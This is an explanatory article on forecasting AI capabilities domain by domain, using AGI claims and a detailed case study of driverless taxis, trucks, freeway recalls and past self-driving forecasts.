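# Forecasting when AI capabilities arrive, task domain by task domain

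## What does it mean to forecast by domain instead of by date?

AI forecasting means estimating when computer systems will be able to do things that so far only people can do. Governments, companies and individuals use these estimates to plan regulation, investment and careers. Most estimates give a single year in which AI will match humans. A forecast by domain instead gives each kind of task its own set of probabilities over dates.

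Forecasting by domain is worth the extra length because "when will AI do X?" has a single answer only if X is a single task. A doctor's work includes reading scans, breaking bad news to families and setting broken wrists, and there is no reason to expect machines to manage all of these in the same decade. Two people can give dates years apart and both be right if one is thinking of scans and the other of wrists.

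Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an extreme case of a forecast that is hard to check, because the term has no agreed definition. It roughly means AI as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the critic Gary Marcus asked in reply whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. Among the nine open forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), one reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Another is that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, with no upgrade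 to the model, which people can at least check.

### Domains, thresholds and arrival dates

A *task domain* is a group of tasks, or a set of operating conditions, that gets its own forecast, such as competition mathematics or driving in snow. For each domain, the forecaster states a *threshold*, the level of performance, reliability and autonomy at which the capability counts as present. The threshold also needs to specify the software used in testing, because seemingly minor details can decide whether a system meets it. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether an AI agent can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so it would meet a 90% threshold only in the second case.

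The *arrival date* is the date on which a system first meets the threshold in a domain. Write it T_d, where d stands for the domain. Nobody knows T_d in advance, so the forecast takes the form of a curve:

F_d(t) = P(T_d ≤ t)

F_d(t) is the probability that the capability has arrived in domain d by date t. The curve never falls as t moves later, because a capability that has arrived by one date has also arrived by every later date. It may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the capability might never arrive. The *median* is the date at which the curve reaches 50%. It doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. One forecaster with a median of 2031 may be nearly sure the capability will arrive between 2029 and 2033, while another with the same median would not be surprised if it arrived in 2050.

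This invented example covers three domains: preparing a small firm's annual accounts, reading hospital scans with no radiologist checking, and repairing home plumbing. Each percentage is the forecaster's probability that the capability will have arrived by the end of that year.

| Domain | By 2027 | By 2031 | By 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50% | 80% | 95% | 2027 |
| Scans | 15% | 50% | 85% | 2031 |
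| Home plumbing | 2% | 10% | 50% | 2040 |

The *arrival share* at date t is the fraction of domains in which the capability has arrived by then. A forecaster who thinks some domains matter more can weight them, for instance by wages or hours worked. With equal weights, the expected share at the end of 2031 is the average of that column, (80 + 50 + 10) / 3, or about 47%. The actual share will be none, a third, two thirds or all of the domains; 47% is the average of these outcomes, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a similar split between generality (how many tasks a system can do) and capability (how well it does each), which researchers at Google DeepMind drew in 2023. The arrival share measures generality once a threshold sets how well a system must perform.

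Each row of the table comes from a *marginal distribution*, the probabilities for one domain's arrival date taken alone. The rows don't show how the dates are related. With an 80% chance for accounts and a 50% chance for scans by the end of 2031, the chance that machines can do both by then could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. It is 50% if scans arrive by then only if accounts do too, 40% if the two are unrelated (0.8 × 0.5), and 30% if scans arrive in every future where accounts do not. To calculate the chance of both, the forecaster needs a *joint distribution*, which gives a probability to every combination of dates.

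A list of forecasts can easily leave unclear whether a probability applies to each item or to all of them together. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) listed ten developments to which he gave more than 50% by the end of 2025, and a reader had to ask which he meant. Ten events with a 60% chance each will all happen about 0.6% of the time if they are independent, but 60% of the time if either all of them happen or none do.

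### Three dates from one table

Suppose the three medians are certain, so that accounts arrive in 2027, scans in 2031 and plumbing in 2040. A journalist asks three people when AI will be able to do skilled work. An investor says 2027, because the first capability to arrive will move markets. A labour economist says 2031, because by then AI can do most of the list. A trade-union official says 2040, because until then at least one trade still needs people. Their answers span thirteen years even though they agree about every row of the table.

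Any single date for "AI" is a summary of this sort. The investor has taken the smallest of the T_d, the union official the largest, and the economist the date on which the arrival share passes one half. When the dates are uncertain, the median for the first arrival can fall before 2027 and the median for the last after 2040, because any of the three arrivals may come early or late. Agreement on a year can also be misleading. If a fourth person says 2031 and means every domain, she names the same year as the economist, but their dates for plumbing differ by nine years.

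Definitions of AGI differ in this way too. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, compares several. Google DeepMind researchers proposed that a system should at least match the median adult on all ten cognitive faculties in a list, which makes AGI a last arrival. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is an arrival share weighted by economic value. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang about an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion, which is a single threshold in one rather narrow domain. Huang replied that this had already been achieved, and added that the company would not have to stay that valuable.

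The choice of summary matters more the further apart the arrival dates lie. Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that definitions of AGI once looked interchangeable because people expected AI to climb smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human level, and so to meet all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI's abilities have turned out jagged, meaning uneven compared with a human's, and large gaps between the dates are now likely. Toner recommends dropping the term "AGI" and naming the milestone one has in mind, such as fully automated AI research.

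*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the all-domain definition, "every task at expert level", stays coherent however uneven the progress. Language models largely drafted the text of this review for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. Uneven progress does make it harder to tell how close AGI is. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains. In the invented example, two thirds of the list is done by 2031, and the last third takes nine more years.

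Ngo proposed keeping a single scale that ranks AI systems by the length of task, in human working time, at which they beat most experts, such as a "one-hour AGI" or a "one-month AGI". One commenter objected that summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might both take a person a month, yet AI could soon write the summary, while inventing the sensor might require algorithms that nobody has. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all tasks of equal length at once, but he still expected it to master them closer together than people would expect without his scale. This is a claim about the joint distribution of arrival dates, so checking it requires dates for each domain.

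### A passed test, a reliable product, wide use

Even within one domain, a date can refer to different events. A system may pass a laboratory test of reading scans, then a company may sell a product that reads them reliably in an ordinary hospital, and later most hospitals may use it. The test and the product are separate thresholds, each with its own arrival date. Wide use needs a third date because it also depends on buyers, regulators and budgets. With three such events in each of three domains, there are nine dates that someone might call the arrival of AI.

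Researchers divide the sequence at slightly different points. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates AI methods, applications and adoption. In slides on the same work, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals making simple apps with AI as early adoption. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability exists, when it is deployed in widely used products or workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct.

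The size of the gaps is in dispute. Sarma and colleagues recall that productivity gains from electric power in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is limited evidence for short gaps, because it measures how quickly people took up a product, not whether the product met a demanding threshold in any particular domain.

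Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the gap between a general capability and a useful product differs vastly from one domain to another. They suspect this is why people disagree about whether a given model is AGI, since each person is picturing a different domain. Some of the gap has nothing to do with ability. They argue that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people, and they think it should not and will not. A forecaster who gives a date for "AI medical research" therefore has to say whether the date assumes such experiments are allowed.

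### Which decisions need the detail

A student who enters medical school in 2026 planning to become a radiologist will qualify in the mid-2030s at the earliest. A general date for AI is of little use to her. She needs a forecast of when AI will be able to read scans, and preferably also of when hospitals will widely use it. A licensing board deciding whether software may sign off a scan alone needs evidence that a product reads scans reliably, which progress in accounting doesn't provide.

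Safety preparation in a particular field also requires a forecast for that field, but of an earlier event. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. They would base labour policy on observed effects such as displacement and falling wages, but they warn that retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to build and must be in place before those effects appear. They think support for research and computing infrastructure should go ahead whatever the forecast.

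Other decisions depend on one date. A government with a single emergency plan for dangerous capabilities has to be ready when the first of them arrives, while a reform of income support for a world with little paid work would wait until the arrival share is high. One domain might also determine the timing of many others. If AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply, the arrival date for AI research matters more than the rest of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen but concede that it could, and they want early warning of it. They add that a declaration of AGI would not provide that warning, because a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

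Contracts are the clearest case of a decision that needs a single date, and the best-known example is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under terms from October 2025, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI, so a great deal of money depended on when one loosely defined event occurred. On April 27, 2026, the companies replaced that condition with fixed dates. Payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as quoted by Willison (2026), and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, as The Decoder reported.

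## In what order did driverless driving arrive?

Driverless taxis in the United States began operating on quiet suburban streets in 2020, dense city streets in 2022 and freeways in November 2025. Freeway service has since stopped twice. The cars still cannot handle flooded roads, and nobody has confirmed a public driverless ride in snow. Driverless trucks, by contrast, started on the interstate.

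### Operational design domains and automation levels

No company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. Each driverless system has an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, hours and places its maker designed it for. One domain might cover streets with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour in part of Phoenix, at any hour, in dry weather or light rain. The car should not start a trip outside those conditions, and it should stop safely if the weather becomes unsuitable on the way. Companies expand by adding conditions, and forecasters can treat each addition as a task domain.

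SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the car only warns the driver or briefly intervenes, as with emergency braking. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without anyone taking over, but it only operates within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system has no such limits. The robotaxis of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operate at Level 4.

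People can still help a Level 4 car remotely. Waymo's remote staff step in when a vehicle meets a problem, which is why Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, prefers to call the cars "highly automated" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A threshold of "no human involved" would therefore give a later date than "nobody in the driver's seat".

The level of automation can reverse the order in which domains arrive. At Level 2, freeways came first. Tesla's Autopilot steered on them from 2015, and Tesla's software for city streets reached its first customers in 2020. The Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz launched in Germany in 2022 worked only on motorways, in slow traffic. Robotaxis reached freeways last. Freeways came early at Level 2 because keeping to a lane behind another car is fairly easy, and the human deals with problems such as a burst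 tyre or a closed lane. The arrival date for self-driving on freeways differs by ten years depending on whether the human or the car has to handle those problems.

### Suburbs, city streets, night and rain

For every entry in the table, the threshold is that a member of the public can ride with nobody in the driver's seat. Each date is when the first company met that threshold in the United States.

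| Condition | First public driverless rides | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban streets | October 2020, near Phoenix (Waymo) | In service |
| Dense city streets | February 2022, San Francisco (Cruise) | In service with Waymo; Cruise has closed |
| Night | By February 2022, San Francisco (Cruise) | In service |
| Rain and fog | Around 2022, for rain and light fog | In service outside severe storms |
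| Freeways | November 2025, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Waymo) | Suspended in every market |
| Flooded roads | Not arrived | Waymo pauses service |
| Snow | No confirmed public ride | Testing; Denver service open since September |

The date driverless driving reached the suburbs depends heavily on whether the service had to be open to the public. Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone in a Google prototype in Austin in 2015. Waymo began testing with an empty driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in 2017, and opened a taxi service in the area in December 2018 with employees at the wheel. Ordinary customers could not ride without an employee in the car until October 2020. Chandler has wide roads, little rain and few pedestrians, so it was about as easy a place to start as any American city.

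San Francisco was harder. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company to carry the public there without drivers. Its 2021 permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) covered only the hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in weather no worse than rain and light fog. Driverless taxis therefore worked at night in San Francisco before they worked by day. The streets were emptiest at night, so this order doesn't show that darkness makes driving easier for a computer.

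In August 2023 a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. Driverless service on dense city streets continued because Waymo kept operating, even though Cruise had reached those streets first. Waymo dropped its San Francisco waiting list in June 2024 and opened to everyone in its Los Angeles service area that November.

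Waymo's expansion sped up after that. In September 2026 it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company told Sataua that it now gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

Driverless driving in rain or fog has no clear arrival date, because both vary in severity. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions the company's system already handled. The post gave no rainfall rate or visibility distance, so a forecaster could not use it to settle a question about heavy rain.

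### Freeways, and two withdrawals

A spokesperson told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before passengers could ride in them there. Waymo employees began riding in driverless cars on Phoenix freeways in January 2024. The company opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, and later in Miami and Austin.

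On April 11, 2026, and five more times on April 19, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had measures in place to spot such closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the committee imposed restrictions again the next day. Waymo described these events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, which published the account as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

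The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those Waymo considered capable of driving on freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the cars and carried out the recall by sending them a software update. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, slowed them when they detected a possible one, and gave avoiding the zone higher priority relative to other freeway hazards. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

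It isn't entirely clear when Waymo resumed freeway driving. Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25, but press reports put the return of rides in late July. On July 30, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days". Both dates would be right if Waymo first ran the cars without public passengers or restarted in other places, but its report doesn't specify.

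The repair did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the company had already made corrections after May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

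On November 19 the company filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One dealt with closed freeway lanes, and the other with cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight freeway incidents between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo updated its software, and says three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. The DMV dates a three-car incident to the day before the update, so either there were two such incidents or one of the dates is wrong. If Wilkins's order is correct, the update also failed. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reported that the cars were still off the freeways at the end of November.

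By the definition of an arrival date, public driverless freeway rides arrived in November 2025, and the later withdrawals don't change that date. An *in-service rule* counts a capability as present only while it is in use. Under that rule, the capability was present from November 2025 to May 2026 and from about late July to November 2026, and has been absent since. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 had given an 80% chance to "public driverless freeway rides by the end of 2026". She was right if this meant that rides would start by then, but if it meant that they would be running on the last day of 2026, she will be right only if Waymo returns to freeways within weeks.

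### Floods and snow

A driverless taxi needs to recognise a flooded road and avoid it without blocking other traffic. Waymo recalled its software in May 2026 because, on faster roads, a car might detect water it could not cross and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

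*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended service during a storm on November 18, after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Five days later, Waymo stopped Bay Area service before the next storm arrived. Forecasters expected heavy rain on top of the highest tides of the year, and the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The second pause is much weaker evidence than the first of what the cars could not do, because the city's advice applied to human drivers too.

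Driving in snow is harder to place in this order. In its October 2025 post, Waymo reported tens of thousands of miles of testing and training in snow, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It described software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road and adjusts speed and braking when grip falls, but said this work was unfinished. Waymo would set "clear guidelines" for when cars would run in local conditions once it had validated the system. A city can therefore have a winter service that stops whenever it snows.

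Waymo opened in Denver, which gets plenty of snow, on September 1, 2026. Rides went first to selected users of its app, with more joining over time, according to Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*. Kast and Grainer (2026), in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, report that the company began testing without drivers there in October. Denver opened in late summer and the Detroit cars were in a test phase, so it is not established that any member of the public has ridden through snow in a Waymo with no driver.

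The coming winter could settle it, if the question is precise enough. Waymo already operates in a snowy city, but it may not yet carry paying passengers without a driver while snow covers the road. A precise question would ask about the latter and specify how much snow, since a light dusting and a whiteout are about as different for a driverless car as a suburb and a freeway.

### Trucks started on the highway

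Aurora, a company that automates heavy trucks, began commercial driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in late April 2025. It had not first run a taxi service or driven in quiet suburbs. At first the trucks ran by day and in good weather. Aurora added night driving that summer and a route between Fort Worth and El Paso in the autumn. In early 2026 it announced an extension to Phoenix and driving in rain, fog and high wind.

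Whether those trucks were driverless also depends on the threshold. Weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked it to. According to Aurora, the observer did not drive, so the system still worked at Level 4. But a haulage company would not have saved a driver's wage, because someone still had to sit in the cab. Aurora planned to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, with nobody on board during 2026.

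Driverless trucks started on highways because long-distance freight travels there. A trucking company that avoids highways has hardly any business, whereas a taxi company can earn money at 30 miles per hour and add freeways later. A truck can also shuttle between two depots beside an interstate, on one route that its operator knows in detail, and it can wait for better weather without stranding a passenger.

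Aurora's trucks began driverless highway runs only about seven months before Waymo offered driverless highway rides to the public. Highway driving came first for Aurora but late for Waymo, mostly because Waymo had already spent five years carrying people on streets. The truck record therefore doesn't show that highways are easier than cities. The dates are consistent with driverless highway driving becoming practical in about 2025 for both trucks and cars, although two companies are a very small sample.

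### Why taxis found freeways difficult

Freeways are difficult for driverless cars because of the high speeds and the limits on what a car can do when it is unsure. Much of the industry had expected them to be the easy part because they have the real advantages of no crossing pedestrians and no left turns through oncoming traffic.

A car at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres every second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed:

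d = v² / 2a

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour and about 60 metres from 65, not counting reaction time. At the higher speed, its sensors therefore have to identify a cone or a piece of lost cargo correctly from much further away. A crash at 65 also involves nearly five times the energy of one at 30.

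A robotaxi that can't interpret a situation on a city street can stop. It may hold up a bus, but it will rarely kill anyone. Stopping in a freeway lane can cause the crash it was meant to avoid, and the shoulder may be narrow, blocked or missing, so the car has to keep moving while it works out what to do. This probably helps to explain the construction-zone incidents. In the report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed them partly to software that wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zone. Keeping clear of fast traffic is sensible on most of a freeway, but it becomes dangerous when it takes the car close to a road crew.

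Unusual events are also rarer per mile on a freeway, so a company collects examples of them more slowly. A city car encounters double-parked vans and confused pedestrians all day. A freeway car may have to drive far more miles to encounter as many overnight closures or police traffic breaks, and simulation helps only with events that engineers have thought of. When Waymo launched freeway rides, its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving easy to learn but very hard to master without a human as backup.

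Rare events make safety expensive to prove, too. Suppose human drivers have a fatal crash rate of r per mile. If a driverless fleet covers n miles without one, it can show with 95% confidence that its own rate is below r only when

n ≥ 3 / r (approximately)

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at RAND, applied this reasoning to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. Interstates have fewer deaths per mile than other American roads, so the fleet would need more miles to beat the human record there. On a road with half the average death rate, it would need 550 million. Companies use simulations, closed tracks and less severe crashes to get an answer sooner, but they have to justify using each one to predict deaths that nobody has yet observed.

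Waymo's fleet had driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles by June 2026. The company told Sataua that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Reimer cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a somewhat different product drove the older miles. Public freeway service was only seven months old in June and had been suspended for part of that time, so the average presumably reflects city driving more than freeway driving. The DMV's order concerned only that one domain and the workers in it, and a fleet can be dangerous in one domain even if it is much safer than people overall.

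### Technical limits and human decisions

The dates in the table reflect a mix of what the vehicles could do and what somebody chose to allow. California's permits help to separate the two. By March 2024, state regulators had cleared Waymo to carry paying passengers on freeways without a driver. Public freeway rides began about twenty months later, so the delay in California came from Waymo's own testing and judgement of the risk.

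The November 2026 suspension had both regulatory and technical causes. California's DMV has no authority in other states, so Waymo itself chose to stop in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It told Paoletto that it wanted to "evaluate our performance". It had good technical reasons to stop there, because the cars' weakness in recognising cones existed in every state regardless of what California did, and the April incidents had happened in Phoenix.

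It is harder to tell why Waymo had never offered freeway rides in some areas. In November 2026, according to Potter, it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas but freeway rides in only five of them. The lack of freeway rides in the other ten does not show whether the cars were unable to use the local freeways or the company had not yet introduced the service. A forecaster who counts cities with freeway service would therefore be measuring Waymo's caution and budget as well as its software.

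Before it lets the cars back on freeways, the DMV wants evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timeline. A forecast of their return in California therefore has to include both the time to develop a working repair and the time for the regulator to accept it. After the summer's failed repair, acceptance may well take longer than it did before.

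## Did anyone forecast that order correctly?

None of the best-known forecasts got the whole order right. Forecasters who considered the weather were right to put dry, sunny places ahead of snowy ones. Those who ranked road types put freeways first, which was wrong for self-driving taxis. Companies that gave a single date for self-driving cars usually missed it, and a missed date doesn't show which conditions caused the delay.

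### Promises with a single date

In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said the company would have one million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The roboticist Rodney Brooks counted none at the end of that year (*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*). Musk had also predicted Level 5 driving for 2020 and then, in December, full autonomy for 2021. At the end of 2021 Brooks still counted no Tesla robotaxis (*Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*).

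Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in taxi service by 2021. It pulled out of its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without launching such a car. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise did so in February 2022. The General Motors promise was more useful because it specified dense cities, so readers can check it against the launch there and see that it was a little over two years too early.

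Brooks also tracks a list of industry forecasts that he copied from a website in March 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of the 20 had come due and none of those had come true, even late. The number of forecasts on the list has varied between 20 and 23 across his reviews. Brooks defines "driverless" strictly, so another judge might credit the industry with a few late successes.

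Waymo did better with promises about particular cities. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It then promised five more cities in 2026, for a total of ten, and had 14 by September. These were a company's plans for the next twelve months, which are much easier to get right than a date for a technology that nobody has built.

### Three years and thirty

Google, where Waymo began, once predicted fully autonomous cars within five years. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Tech on Parade in San Francisco* reported that the company had changed its forecast to between five and 30 years, depending on driving conditions.

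Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving car project, explained the wide range of predicted dates in a talk at the SXSW festival in March 2016. He said newspapers gave dates of three years or thirty, and "honestly, it's a bit of both", as quoted in The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). The technology might come first to places with good weather and easy roads, then move to "more and more challenging locations". Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW* adds that only some people could expect it in three years.

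Urmson also ranked types of road in the talk, according to Gizmodo's *What Google’s Self-Driving Car Team Learned From Hitting That Bus*. Freeways would come first because they were easier, then boulevards, then busy city streets. This is the reporter's paraphrase, so Urmson may have put it more cautiously.

Urmson's forecast about weather was correct. Waymo's early driverless rides were in dry Chandler, and Brooks (2020) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that even there the taxis did not run in rain. Brooks (2023) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Cruise's first paid service in San Francisco ran only on nights with good weather. Driverless service in snow remains unproven. Urmson deserves some credit, but he was also describing a plan, since his project became Waymo and Waymo chose where to launch.

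Urmson said snow was hard because it changes the landscape so much that the car's map no longer matches. He thought the cars already handled poor grip better than people do, but Waymo was still working on grip in 2025. The forecast placed snow correctly in the order, though his explanation was probably incomplete.

The three-year estimate, which implied March 2019, was slightly early. Waymo began carrying a few hundred approved riders in Chandler with nobody at the wheel later that year. The thirty-year estimate runs to 2046, so it can't be judged yet.

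The ranking of roads was less accurate. It put freeways first, then boulevards, then busy streets, but for taxis it was right only in putting boulevards before busy streets. Gizmodo describes the ranking as the order in which Google had already introduced its own technology. Those cars had people ready to take over, and the mistake was to assume that the order would stay the same without them.

### Experts also expected freeways first

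Specialists had made the same forecast two years before Urmson's talk. In 2014, Steven Underwood surveyed 20 experts in robotics, cars and transport engineering for *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*. They answered three rounds of questions and saw the group's anonymous results between rounds. Underwood asked when several systems would reach the American market. The table gives the median answer for five of these systems, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

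| System | Experts' median | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shuttle in pedestrian areas | 2016 (2015–2017) | In several US cities by 2018, usually with an attendant |
| Freeway driving, with a driver who takes over when asked | 2018 (2017–2019) | 2022 in Germany, in slow traffic only |
| Freeway driving, with a car that can reach safety by itself | 2019 (2018–2022) | November 2025, in taxis |
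| Freeways and surface streets, with a car that can reach safety by itself | 2025 (2024–2028) | November 2025, in taxis, in limited areas |
| All roads with no driver, such as a robotic taxi | 2030 (2025–2035) | Not on all roads; taxis in limited areas since 2020 |

The experts were about six years too early on when cars would drive on freeways without human help. They reasoned that freeways have no intersections or pedestrians and that all the traffic on a carriageway goes the same way, but they did not account for how hard it is to stop safely at speed. Their date for freeways and surface streets combined looks very accurate only because Waymo added freeways to a street service it already had. The experts had expected freeway driving to come first and then spread to the streets.

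Taxis came last in the survey because Underwood's only question about them was also about driving everywhere. The first driverless taxi services stayed within part of one city and avoided freeways. He did not ask about that kind of service, so the experts had no way to predict it. A forecast split by domain can miss even the most important domain if the survey doesn't include it.

More than 200 people at an automated-vehicle conference answered the same questions and gave dates close to the experts', mostly the same year or a year later. This is weak confirmation, because Underwood had shown them the experts' answers first. The experts may have influenced each other too. Across all the systems, they answered "never" nine times in the first round and once in the third. Underwood took the drop as a sign of growing confidence, but conformity could also explain it.

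The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed industry experts every two years about when they expect autonomous vehicles to arrive, with separate dates for different uses. The expected dates slipped by two to three years on average between 2021 and 2023, according to *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, and by another one to two years by 2025, according to *Where to next?*. That is a delay of three to five years in four years, so on average the expected arrival was about as far away in 2025 as in 2021.

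Some forecasts moved more than others. Between 2023 and 2025, the expected date for private cars that drive themselves in cities moved from 2030 to 2032, while the date for driverless trucking moved only from 2031 to 2032. The date for large-scale robotaxi service moved from 2029 to 2030, but McKinsey's 2023 report had already given 2030, so that delay may not be real. None of these dates has arrived yet. The experts of 2025 also expected robotaxis to come before driverless private cars, but robotaxis were already operating by then.

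### Five dates for driverless taxis

On January 1, 2018, Brooks (2018) published dated forecasts for self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He expected driverless taxis to start in certain cities, or parts of them, and perhaps only at certain hours and in certain weather. Most of his dates are of the form "no earlier than" a given year. Five of them concern taxis. The grades below come from his annual reviews and from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), which he wrote in mid-2026.

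| Taxi service | No earlier than | Outcome so far | Brooks's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | San Francisco, February 2022, without fixed stops | Correct |
| Ten major cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | 14 cities by September 2026, but no such shared use | Shared use unlikely before 2050 |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not reached | Correct, called early |
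| One major city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere | 2032 | Disputed | Open |
| Every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not reached by mid-2026 | Open |

Brooks's original post gave 2022 for the restricted service in one city, but his tables have shown 2021 since January 2022. Waymo opened to the public in Chandler in October 2020, so both dates are too late if Chandler counts; otherwise, he was right with either one. Brooks excludes Chandler because remote staff oversaw the cars and because few Americans would call it a major city.

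Brooks graded the 50-city forecast early because he thought Waymo would be in about ten cities at the end of 2026 and could not multiply that by five in a year. Waymo has since grown faster than he assumed. It was in 15 metropolitan areas in November, so it would need to slightly more than triple that number by the end of 2027. That still looks unlikely, but less so than when Brooks graded the forecast. The result also depends on how one counts, because one metropolitan area can contain several of the country's 100 biggest cities. Brooks noted in 2020 that Chandler is itself one of those cities.

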